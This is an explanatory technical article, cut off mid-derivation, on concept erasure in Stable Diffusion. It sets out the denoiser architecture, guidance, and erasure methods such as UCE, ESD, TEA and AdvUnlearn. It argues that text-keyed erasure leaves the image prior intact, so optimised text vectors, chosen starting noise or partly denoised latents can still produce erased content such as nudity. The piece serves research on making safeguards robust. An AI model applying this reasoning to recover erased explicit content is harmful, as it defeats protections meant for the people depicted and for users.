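# Why erasing a concept through its text prompt leaves a diffusion model able to draw it

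## How does a text-to-image diffusion model use words, and what does it do without them?

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops drawing a chosen thing, such as nudity, a painter's style or a particular person's face, but still draws everything else. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, class it as a form of machine unlearning, which aims to remove something specific from a trained model without training a new one from scratch.

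The demand for erasure comes from the training data. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, too many for anyone to check. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, for instance, Stable Diffusion's training set contains adult material. Stable Diffusion is an open model from 2022, and the example here is version 1.4 because erasure researchers still run many of their experiments on it.

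### Noise and the latent

A diffusion model draws by removing noise. To train one, developers mix random noise into pictures and have a neural network, the denoiser, predict the noise they added. The amount of noise ranges from a faint grain to nearly enough to hide the picture completely. To draw a new picture, a sampling program starts from pure noise, has the denoiser predict the noise, and removes some of it. After a few dozen rounds of this, a clean picture remains.

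Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than in its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people can barely see, and that a denoiser working on pixels spends much of its computation on that detail. So they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into the latent and a decoder turns the latent back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers. After denoising, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

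The noising follows a simple formula:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the clean latent, ε is random Gaussian noise, and t is the timestep, which runs from 1 to 1,000. The coefficient aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so z₁ is almost the clean latent and z₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise.

The denoiser takes three inputs: the noisy latent zₜ, the timestep t, and a set of text vectors c. The vectors come from the text encoder, a separate network that turns a prompt into one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). For Stable Diffusion, CompVis took a ready-made encoder from CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained to match pictures with captions, and left it unchanged. Writing ε̂ for the denoiser's prediction, the training loss is the average of

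‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

over pictures, noise samples and timesteps. Nothing in this loss scores whether a picture matches its prompt. The caption helps only as far as it helps in guessing the noise. If a blurred orange patch could be a cat or a cushion, the word "cat" improves the guess.

### Inside the denoiser

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through several resolutions and then enlarges it, with direct links between layers of the same size. (Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer in which text and image share attention layers.) The U-Net mostly repeats one kind of block.

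A block begins with convolutions, which update each position in the image from its near neighbours. This stage also takes in the timestep, which indicates how much noise the image should contain. Self-attention then compares each position with every other position in the same image, which is how the left side of a face can come to match the right. A small network then processes each position separately. None of these layers takes text as an input.

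Cross-attention is the layer that does. *Attention* in general is a way of looking things up: a query goes out, the layer compares it with a set of keys, and it returns a mixture of the values that belong to the best-matching keys. In cross-attention the queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the text. Rombach and colleagues give the formula as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

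where

Q = W_Q · (image features), K = W_K · (text vectors), V = W_V · (text vectors).

The three W matrices are learned, and d is the length of a query vector. For each position in the image, the product QKᵀ gives one score per token. The softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one. The layer then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions and adds the result to the image features at that position.

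Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the queries and keys in the formula determine where in the picture a word acts, while the values and the output matrix that follows them determine which visual features it adds there. Where a word acts changes from step to step as the picture takes shape, but the features come from a fixed linear map of the text vectors, which is the same at every step. Given the prompt "a red sofa", the positions where a sofa is forming will put more weight on "red" as the sofa becomes clearer, but the features that "red" contributes stay the same.

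According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the U-Net has cross-attention layers at three of its resolutions. After the first of these layers, the image features carry some influence from the words, so later convolutions process text-influenced features but never receive the text itself. The *text pathway* is the text encoder plus the cross-attention layers. The *visual pathway* is the computation by which the denoiser turns the current noisy latent into image structure, whatever the prompt. Rombach and colleagues built their block by extending an existing image denoiser that had no text input, and they note that removing the cross-attention and the small position-by-position network leaves that older denoiser.

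The text pathway is also narrow. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the weights in different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net to compare the effects of retraining each part.

| Part of the U-Net | Weights (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, keys and values only | 19.2 | 2.2% |
| Cross-attention, all | 44.0 | 5.1% |
| Self-attention | 49.6 | 5.8% |
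| Everything outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 94.9% |
| All linear and convolutional weights | 859.3 | 100% |

Only the 19.2 million key and value weights take text vectors as input. The other cross-attention weights produce queries from the image or carry the result back into it. The 19.2 million figure measures how much of the model receives text directly, but it doesn't show where the model stores its knowledge of, say, a painter's brushwork, since a small part of a network may matter a great deal.

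### The empty prompt

How the denoiser behaves without a caption depends on whether it was also trained without captions. If every training picture came with a caption, nothing in its training ensures that it will produce sensible results when the caption is missing.

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) needed predictions both with and without a condition. They found it simpler to train one network than two, so they replaced the condition with a fixed blank in some of the training examples, chosen at random. The same weights then learn both tasks, and the model grows no larger. In text-to-image models, the blank is usually an empty prompt.

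CompVis dropped 10% of the captions during the last round of training for Stable Diffusion 1.4. That round lasted 225,000 steps with 2,048 pictures in each, so the denoiser worked on a picture without a caption roughly 46 million times. The model card lists no caption dropping for the 946,000 steps before that. The model therefore learned its unconditional prediction, which is its output for an empty prompt, late in training, starting from weights that captioned training had already shaped.

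The cross-attention layers still run when the prompt is empty. The text encoder produces vectors from the start and end markers and the padding, and because the softmax weights must add up to one, every position in the image still receives a weighted average of the value vectors computed from them. But the encoder's vectors are the same for every picture, so they carry no information about any particular one, and the denoiser must predict the noise from the latent and the timestep.

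How well the model can predict the noise without a prompt depends on how much noise there is. Because it is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is the average noise over all the training pictures that could have produced the noisy latent. Near t = 1,000, almost any picture could have produced it, so the prediction is vague. Halfway through denoising, the latent may already show a dark vertical shape against a pale band, which far fewer pictures fit. If most of those pictures are churches under a bright sky, removing the predicted noise brings out a steeple, even though the model was never given the word "church".

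In this way the denoiser learns which images are likely, and this knowledge is called its *image prior*. The prior is enough to generate images without text. Rombach and colleagues trained several of their models on pictures alone, one on churches, one on bedrooms and two on faces. With no text input, these models produced new images of churches, bedrooms and faces from pure noise. Each model had a narrow subject, whereas Stable Diffusion's prior covers whatever its developers collected from the web, and a user who gives it an empty prompt and random noise cannot choose what appears.

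### Classifier-free guidance

The unconditional prediction is more than a curiosity, because the sampling program uses it on nearly every ordinary prompted image. At each step it runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt, and combines the results:

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans use a weight w instead, where s = 1 + w. The bracketed term is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. With s = 1 the formula gives the prompted prediction, and larger values exaggerate the difference. CompVis's example code uses s = 7.5. If the two predictions are equal, the bracketed term is zero and the sampler follows the unconditional prediction for any value of s.

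Exaggeration improves image quality but reduces variety. Rombach and colleagues measured this on a model that draws from class labels instead of prompts. A guidance scale of 1.5 lowered the model's FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 10.56 to 3.60. It also lowered recall, a measure of how much of the variety in real images the model covers, from 0.62 to 0.48.

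Bayes' rule explains what the formula is doing. It needs one more idea, the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image x. The score is the direction in which a small change to x would make it more probable. A denoiser's noise prediction is, up to sampling and training error, the score multiplied by minus the noise level, so statements about scores carry over to noise predictions. Bayes' rule says that p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x) / p(c). Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to x. The term p(c) does not depend on x and drops out, which leaves

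∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x).

The first term on the right is the image prior: it points towards a more likely picture. The second points towards a picture that the caption would suit better. It is also equal to the difference between the prompted and the unconditional score, which is the quantity in the bracket above. Guidance therefore multiplies the second term by s and leaves the first as it was:

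∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log p(c | x).

The method is called "classifier-free" because Ho and Salimans got the second term by subtraction, whereas an earlier method got it from a separately trained image classifier.

The difference between the scores with and without the prompt is exactly the gradient of a classifier only if both scores are exact. A real denoiser estimates these scores, and nothing in its architecture forces the estimates to be the gradient of any probability, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. The equation also has two separate terms, but one network computes both predictions with the same weights, so the equation doesn't show that the network stores its image prior and its knowledge of words separately.

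### Starting noise and deterministic sampling

The first diffusion samplers added a little fresh noise at every step, so the same starting point could lead to different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that a sampler can leave the fresh noise out, with no change to the trained network. Their method, DDIM, has two parts at each step. It first uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent:

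ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

This is the noising formula solved for z₀. It then mixes the same predicted noise back in, at the slightly lower strength that belongs to the next step:

zₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

Neither line involves chance, so for a given model, guidance scale and sequence of steps, the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image.

The starting noise strongly affects the picture. Song and colleagues worked with models that had no prompts, so in their experiments the starting noise alone determined the picture. When they kept the noise fixed and changed the number of steps, the picture's high-level features stayed the same. When they blended two starting noises, the results formed a meaningful transition between the two noises' pictures. They could also turn an existing image back into a starting noise that regenerated it with very little error.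 In a model with prompts, the starting noise is a second input that affects what appears in the picture, and it reaches the denoiser without passing through the text encoder.

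## What do text-keyed erasure methods change inside the model?

Most erasure methods act on the other input, the words. They differ in which weights they change and in the prompts under which they define the change. The prompts matter because a method can alter layers that never receive text and still derive the whole change from how the denoiser behaves when the prompt is "nudity". A method is *text-keyed* if the concept's words or text vectors define its edit or training target, whichever weights it changes.

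### Rewriting keys and values

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, a method that calculates new weights with a formula instead of training them. UCE edits only W_K and W_V, the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer. The user names each concept to erase and a replacement for it, such as "art" for a painter's style or the empty prompt for nudity. After the edit, the concept's text vector should produce the keys and values that the replacement's vector produced before.

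Write E for the set of concepts to erase, cᵢ for the text vector of one of them, and cᵢ* for the vector of its replacement. The target output is then vᵢ* = W_old cᵢ*. A second set, P, lists concepts to preserve. For each key or value matrix, UCE finds the W that minimises

Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the erased concepts map to their replacements' outputs, and the second is small when the preserved concepts keep their old outputs. This is a least-squares problem, so setting the derivative to zero gives the best W directly:

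W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) · C⁻¹, where C = Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ

C acts as a covariance matrix for the text vectors on both lists. It has an inverse only if those vectors span every dimension of the text space, so UCE adds one artificial vector per dimension to the preserved list. Subtracting W_old gives the change in the weights:

ΔW = Σ_E (vᵢ* − W_old cᵢ) · cᵢᵀ C⁻¹

Each term is the new output minus the old one, multiplied by the concept's vector and scaled by the inverse covariance. When the edited layer receives a text vector x, the product cᵢᵀC⁻¹x is a single number that measures how far x overlaps with the concept, after allowing for the other vectors on the lists. The layer multiplies the difference between the new and old outputs by this number and adds the result to its old output for x. If the number is zero, x gets the same keys and values as before.

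The formula trades off erasure against preservation. For a single erased concept c, let C_P be the preserved vectors' part of C, and let s = cᵀC_P⁻¹c. The edit moves the concept's output only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way from old to new, or 90% of the way if s is 9. A concept whose vector points in much the same direction as the preserved ones has a small s, so the edit moves it less.

The solution also has a simpler form. Every target equals W_old cᵢ*, so W_old factors out:

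W = W_old · A, where A = I + Σ_E (cᵢ* − cᵢ) · cᵢᵀ C⁻¹

UCE replaces each key and value matrix W in the 16 cross-attention layers with WA. The matrix A depends only on text vectors, so it is the same in every layer and for both keys and values. Given a text vector x, the edited model therefore computes exactly what the original model would compute from Ax. This has the same effect as placing one linear map between the text encoder and an unedited denoiser.

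Later closed-form methods refine the calculation and still write the result into cross-attention. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so other words in a prompt can carry traces of the erased phrase. MACE (mass concept erasure) begins with a closed-form edit meant to deal with these traces. It then trains a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank correction to the weights, for each concept and fuses the adapters in another closed-form step. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), this allows MACE to erase up to 100 concepts at once. The method in *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a UCE-style update to produce sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero.

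In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) question whether text vectors are the right starting point. A prompt's text vectors stay the same throughout denoising, but the output of a cross-attention layer also depends on the latent, the timestep and the layer. They collected these outputs while the model denoised under a few prompts for the concept, then trained a classifier on them to recognise the concept. On prompts with new wording, its recall was about five times that of a similar classifier based on text vectors. Their method, CASE, removes the directions found in the layer outputs. It therefore accounts for the image as well as the text, but it still collects its data using the concept's prompts and folds the result into the same key and value matrices.

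### Fine-tuning against the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the denoiser instead. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the distribution they would like the edited model to have. An image x should become less likely the better it fits the concept c:

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms and gradients, and applying Bayes' rule as in the derivation of guidance, turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

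target = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)]

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with s = −η, so the target moves away from the concept instead of towards it.

Training needs no existing pictures, because the model generates its own. In each round, the model being edited partly generates an image from the concept's prompt. A frozen copy of the original denoiser predicts the noise in this unfinished latent twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the training program combines the two predictions into a target. It then adjusts the edited model's weights so that the model's prediction with the prompt moves closer to that target. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran 1,000 such updates, with one latent in each.

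Suppose the fit is perfect and the edited model's unconditional prediction does not change. At guidance scale s, the sampler then uses

ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) − s · η · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)],

where both predictions come from the original model. With η = 1 and the scale of 7.5 in CompVis's example code, the prompt "nudity" pushes the picture away from nudity as hard as it once pulled it closer. UCE's edit for nudity has a different ideal result. If the concept's keys and values match those of the empty prompt, the bracket is zero and the word has no effect. So UCE aims to neutralise the word, whereas ESD aims to reverse it.

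ESD has two variants that share this target but train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues motivate the split with two similar pictures of cars, one drawn from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the word was present, while self-attention contributed to them in both cases.

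"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends ESD-x for erasing a named artist's style. With "Van Gogh" as the target, ESD-x removed his style when the prompt named him and barely affected images in other painters' styles. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from those images. The paper recommends ESD-u for nudity, because many prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity.

The "u" in ESD-u stands for "unconditional" and refers to the layers it trains, not the training prompts. Both variants train only on the concept's prompt. The frozen copy supplies the unconditional prediction used in the target, and the loss has no term for the edited model's prediction from an empty prompt. The Van Gogh test shows that ESD-u's changes also affect other prompts, since all prompts use the same visual layers, but the loss neither rewards nor limits this effect.

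Method papers describe the intended edits. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked the actual changes by comparing the weights of edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the original. Their ESD-x copy had changes in all 64 cross-attention matrices, four in each layer. The ESD-u copy had changes in 218 modules, none in cross-attention. UCE and MACE had each changed the same 32 cross-attention matrices, the keys and values, and MACE's text encoder was identical to the original.

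Two methods published in 2026 also changed only cross-attention weights in this comparison. SPEED changed just the 16 value matrices, which hold about 1% of the denoiser's weights, so it edits what a word adds to the picture but not where the word acts. SDErasure changed all 64 cross-attention matrices in the copy Shi and colleagues tested. Other uses of the method may differ, because SDErasure varies its scope with the concept, and its developers also report updating all attention layers for explicit content.

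### Editing the text encoder

A developer can also leave the denoiser unchanged and change the vectors it receives. ReFACT (2023) does this with a closed-form update to the CLIP text encoder, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

A recent example is *TEA*, or Text Encoder Alignment (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Training takes five seconds and uses 50 explicit prompts, each with five "anchor" prompts that describe the same scene without nudity, all written by a language model. A small network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the text vectors of explicit prompts from those of anchor prompts, while the text encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator cannot tell apart. A second loss keeps the anchor prompts' vectors close to those from the original encoder, so the explicit prompts' vectors move toward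 them.

Farashah and colleagues support the design with a short proof. Let h(z) be the probability that the frozen denoiser draws the concept when it receives text vectors z, averaged over random starting noise. Let R_c be the average of h over explicit prompts and R_a its average over anchor prompts. Then

R_c ≤ R_a + D

where D is the largest gap that any classifier of a chosen kind can achieve between the share of explicit prompts it flags and the share of anchor prompts it flags. The class of classifiers must include those that apply a threshold to h. If none of them can tell the two groups of vectors apart, D is zero, and explicit prompts produce the concept no more often than anchor prompts do.

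The proof requires the denoiser to be frozen. Training changes which vectors a prompt produces, but it cannot change h, so any vectors that led the denoiser to draw the concept before will still do so. The bound also relies on averaging over random starting noise, so it does not apply to starting noise that someone has chosen.

Farashah and colleagues measured how well the alignment worked by training simple classifiers on the encoder's vectors. In the original encoder, the classifiers could separate explicit prompts from anchor prompts at every layer. TEA made the two groups harder to separate at every transformer layer, especially the last ones. Explicit prompts remained almost perfectly separable from unrelated picture captions, so TEA had not collapsed all the encoder's vectors together.

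### Erasing the detours as well

After an edit defined by one phrase, reworded prompts can still bring the erased concept back, and so can text vectors optimised for that purpose. UCE's formula shows why such vectors exist. The edited model responds to a vector x exactly as the original responded to Ax. If A has an inverse, some x satisfies Ax = c, where c is the concept's vector, and the edited model responds to that x as the original responded to the concept. This x need not correspond to any real words. Text-robust methods search for such vectors and erase them too.

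RECE does this within the closed-form approach. It makes a UCE-style edit, derives a text vector that recovers the concept from the edited model, edits again to cover that vector, and then repeats the cycle. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs three such rounds when it uses RECE as a baseline. Each round adds to the list of vectors to erase but still changes only the cross-attention projections.

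AdvUnlearn uses training for both halves of the cycle. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set up two nested problems. The inner one searches near the concept's prompt for text that makes the edited model's noise prediction as close as possible to the original model's prediction for the concept. Call the result c*. The outer problem trains the model to minimise

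L_ESD(c*) + γ · average of ‖ε̂_new(zₜ, t, r) − ε̂(zₜ, t, r)‖²

The first term is the ESD loss, with c* in place of the concept's own prompt. The second term, weighted by γ, penalises changes to the model's predictions for 243 harmless prompts r, such as "a photo of" some everyday object. The search starts again after each training step because the edited model has different weak points.

Zhang and colleagues first applied this to the U-Net, as ESD had done, and gained little robustness. Applying it to the text encoder worked much better, so they made that the default. In that version, training changes only the text encoder, and the denoiser keeps its original weights. They also transferred the encoder they had trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen, and it made nudity harder to recover in all three without further training. For styles and objects,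 training the encoder's first layer was enough, but for nudity, robustness kept growing as they trained more layers.

STEREO (2025), which Moon and colleagues list among the methods that erase by gradient training, works in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and finding text vectors that revive it, to collect a varied set of these vectors. The second performs the final erasure in one round of fine-tuning that takes the collected vectors into account.

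RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO define the change over a neighbourhood of text vectors, not just a single phrase. But their searches vary only the text, so they don't look for starting noise or a partly denoised latent that would bring the concept back.

| Method | Weights that change | Text that defines the change |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | The concept's vector, its replacement and a preserved list |
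| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values | The concept's phrase |
| RECE | Cross-attention projections | The concept's vector and vectors that revive it |
| ESD-x | All cross-attention weights | The concept's prompt |
| ESD-u | All U-Net layers outside cross-attention | The concept's prompt |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Optimised text near the concept's prompt, and harmless prompts |
| TEA | Text encoder | Pairs of concept and anchor prompts |

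### Why designers work through the text

An alternative to erasure is to remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this for explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, but it only partly worked. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Their detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0.

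Text-keyed edits are usually fast. UCE takes less than a minute and TEA takes seconds. AdvUnlearn is much slower, taking about 22 hours on a single GPU (1,000 rounds at 79 seconds each), though a faster, less robust version takes between three and four hours. None of these methods requires collecting pictures of the concept. To erase a painter's style, a developer needs the painter's name and, in some cases, a list of prompts to protect.

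The edits also do little harm to other images, at least up to a point. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists with UCE and measured image quality with FID (lower is better) and the match between image and caption with the CLIP score (higher is better).

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
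| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

The collapse beyond 100 artists has been attributed to damage to the model's "core visual priors". That seems unlikely, because UCE changes only the key and value matrices. More plausibly, a linear map with 500 corrections also distorts the text vectors of ordinary captions, so the denoiser receives inputs unlike any in its training data.

Changing more of the denoiser can do much more damage. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had an FID of 16.70 in their test before erasure. SalUn, which uses gradients to pick out the U-Net weights most relevant to the concept, raised it to 33.62. ScissorHands and EraseDiff raised it to 128.53 and 233.31, and their images looked much the same whatever the prompt was. Yet EraseDiff's FID was 17.46 when it erased churches, so the harm depends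 on the concept as well as the method.

Erasing a concept through the text encoder can also degrade other images. When Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder with the plain ESD loss, the FID rose to 59.10. Adding harmless prompts to the loss brought it back down to 19.34, so the low damage comes at least partly from this preservation term and not just from the choice of which weights to train.

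Zhang and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues both cite a study by Basu and colleagues, which found that visual attributes depend on a few components of the text encoder but are spread widely across the U-Net. This is a good reason to edit the encoder for controlling what a prompt produces, because a small change there has a large effect. But it does not show that the encoder holds the knowledge of how to draw an attribute, since the encoder only outputs text vectors, which the U-Net has to turn into brushstrokes or skin.

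The last reason is that users who control the model can disable a separate filter. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked explicit images, and anyone could switch it off because the code was public. An edit to the weights can't be switched off in the same way. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues went further and wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their evidence came from testing whether the edited model still drew the concept when someone described it in a prompt.

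## Why does removing the link from word to concept leave the image prior in place?

Erasing a concept through its text prompt aims to change the denoiser's prediction ε̂(zₜ, t, c) for certain text vectors c, and a test with prompts varies only c. Whether the erasure also changes how the denoiser responds to the latent zₜ depends on which weights the method edits. Editing the text encoder provably leaves that response unchanged. A closed-form edit to cross-attention changes it by an amount that depends on the text vectors. Fine-tuning is expected to preserve it, but this has not been proved.

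### Edits to the text encoder

Given a prompt p, the original model predicts ε̂(zₜ, t, E(p)) and the edited model predicts ε̂(zₜ, t, E′(p)), where E is the original text encoder and E′ is the edited one. Both models use the same denoiser ε̂. The proof for TEA used this fact for averages over random starting noise, but it also holds for each latent separately, so the edited model's denoiser can still turn any latent and text vectors into a cat if the original could.

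With deterministic sampling, the same starting noise and the same vectors therefore give exactly the same image as before the edit. Hardening the encoder against reworded prompts doesn't change this, so it also holds for AdvUnlearn's default version, no matter how many prompts that version blocks.

An empty prompt also passes through the encoder, so training may have changed its vectors. The denoiser still responds the same way to the original empty-prompt vectors, but a user who leaves the prompt blank may no longer be sending it those vectors.

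Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, ran into the limits of this approach with a method that edits no weights at all. It estimates how strongly a concept is present in a prompt's text vectors e, as a score ρ between 0 and 1, and subtracts that share of the concept's direction before denoising begins:

e′ = e − ρ · (e_concept − e_empty)

The concept sometimes still appeared in the picture. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the U-Net's priors and call it "latent concept persistence". For instance, a prompt that describes a stable may produce a horse even after the program has subtracted everything horse-like from the text. To address this, they add an optional second pass. A detector checks the finished picture, and if it finds the concept, the program repeats the subtraction more strongly.

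The proof shows only that an unchanged denoiser keeps the abilities it already had. If the original model could never draw a cat without the word "cat", the edited model can't either.

### Edits to cross-attention

UCE changes the key and value matrices, which also process the empty prompt's vectors. An example with two-dimensional text vectors shows what determines how far the edit moves the resulting keys and values.

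Let the old matrix be the identity, so that each vector's output is the vector itself. The concept is (1, 0), and the edit should give it the output (0, 1). The preserved list contains one vector, (0, 1). The empty prompt's vector is (0.1, 1), which is close to the preserved vector but overlaps slightly with the concept. The covariance matrix C is then the identity, and the least-squares formula gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

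| Text vector | Old output | New output | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Preserved (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Empty prompt (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1.1) | 0.14 |

The empty prompt moves a tenth as far as the concept because its overlap with the concept is 0.1, so the result depends on the assumed vectors. If the empty prompt were (0.9, 1), its output would move by 1.27, nearly as far as the concept's. If the preserved list contained (0.1, 1) instead of (0, 1), the formula could satisfy both requirements exactly, and the empty prompt would not move at all.

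*STEDiff* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion's encoder pads each prompt to 77 tokens, with a start token first, then the words, then copies of the end token. Each token gets its own vector, which depends only on that token and the ones before it. The start token's vector is therefore the same for every prompt, but the end tokens' vectors contain information about the words before them. *STEDiff* found that a single end token's vector contained enough of this information to generate an image similar to the full prompt's.

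An empty prompt contains only start and end tokens. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), the text vectors in version 1.4 form three clusters: the start token, the words, and the end token with its padding copies. The vector for the word "nudity" therefore lies in a different cluster from everything in the empty prompt, but the end tokens of the prompt "nudity" lie in the same cluster as the empty prompt's. An edit keyed to the word's own vector should therefore disturb the empty prompt less than one keyed to the end tokens. We can't infer the size of the effect from the clusters alone, because UCE's formula measures overlap only after accounting for all the other vectors on its lists.

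Edits that cover hundreds of concepts can also shift the empty prompt's keys and values further, just as they can distort those of ordinary captions. A small shift in one layer's keys and values doesn't guarantee a small change in the picture, because the edit acts at 16 layers in every denoising step. The calculation does show that an edit of this kind can alter the model's response to a latent only through the keys and values.

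### Fine-tuning under the concept's prompt

ESD's loss applies only to the concept's prompt. Two models that reach the target perfectly therefore have the same loss, even if one behaves like the original for every other prompt and the other avoids the concept for all prompts.

*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines the goal of erasure as a model that gives no probability to images of the concept for any prompt in a limited set. This condition does not cover prompts outside the set. The paper adds a proposition that if small changes to the weights and the prompt bring the concept back, the erasure was not genuine. The proposition is closer to a definition of "genuine" than to a result about any particular method, and it does not establish how a fine-tuned model behaves on prompts outside the set.

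Its behaviour elsewhere depends on spillover: the change at prompts that the loss doesn't mention. For one small training step, calculus gives the size of the spillover. Let J_c be the matrix of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights at the concept's prompt, J_∅ the same matrix at the empty prompt, r the current error (prediction minus target), and λ the step size. For the same latent, a gradient step changes the two predictions by approximately

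at the concept's prompt: −2λ · J_c J_cᵀ r

at the empty prompt: −2λ · J_∅ J_cᵀ r

The predictions for the two prompts move together if they depend on the weights in the same way, but if they depend on them in unrelated ways, J_∅ J_cᵀ is near zero and the empty prompt's prediction hardly moves. For a value matrix in cross-attention, the derivatives contain the text vectors, so this product shrinks when the two prompts' vectors are nearly perpendicular. A convolution receives image features instead, which are similar under both prompts for the same latent, so changing it is more likely to move the empty prompt's prediction too. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) gives a similar reason for tuning the layers outside cross-attention, saying that the effect is more global. In its tests, this removed nudity significantly better than tuning cross-attention.

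Erasing one concept can damage others, to very different degrees. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) erased "cat" with MACE, and the model then failed to draw a tiger on request. Erasing the painter Bosch damaged the model's version of Altdorfer's style. But the effect can be uneven even among prompts for the erased concept. *AEGIS* (2026) compared noise predictions before and after ESD erased nudity, and found a large shift for one group of nudity prompts but only a limited one for another.

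*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erased one object class at a time and measured the damage to the others, which mostly fell on semantically related concepts. Most of the image prior has little to do with the erased concept, so it may be largely spared. But the part that matters here, the ability to draw a cat without the word "cat" in the prompt, is closely related to that word. If damage follows relatedness, erasing "cat" could weaken that ability too. ESD also trains on partly denoised latents generated from the concept's prompt, so the early rounds teach the model to steer away from latents in which the concept is starting to form.

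Fine-tuning can damage an image prior. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) found that, without a condition, models fine-tuned on narrow datasets produced much poorer images than the models they started from. But those models were trained directly on the unconditional prediction, and ESD's are not. The result therefore shows how fragile the prior can be, but it doesn't measure how much training on a single prompt affects it. Much of the prior probably survives erasure by fine-tuning, especially when the method leaves other images undamaged, though a particular method could be an exception.

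### How a half-formed image can stand in for the word

Keeping the prior would matter little if the concept could appear only when a word called for it. To see why it can appear without one, shrink the world to two possible clean images, each a single number. The image z₀ = +1 shows the concept and makes up 1% of the training data. The image z₀ = −1 shows something else and makes up the other 99%. The noisy latent is

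z = a · z₀ + s · ε, with a² + s² = 1.

Here a is the signal scale and s the noise scale (no longer the guidance scale). A denoiser with no prompt has to judge from z alone which image lies underneath. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the concept after seeing z are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of two Gaussian likelihoods:

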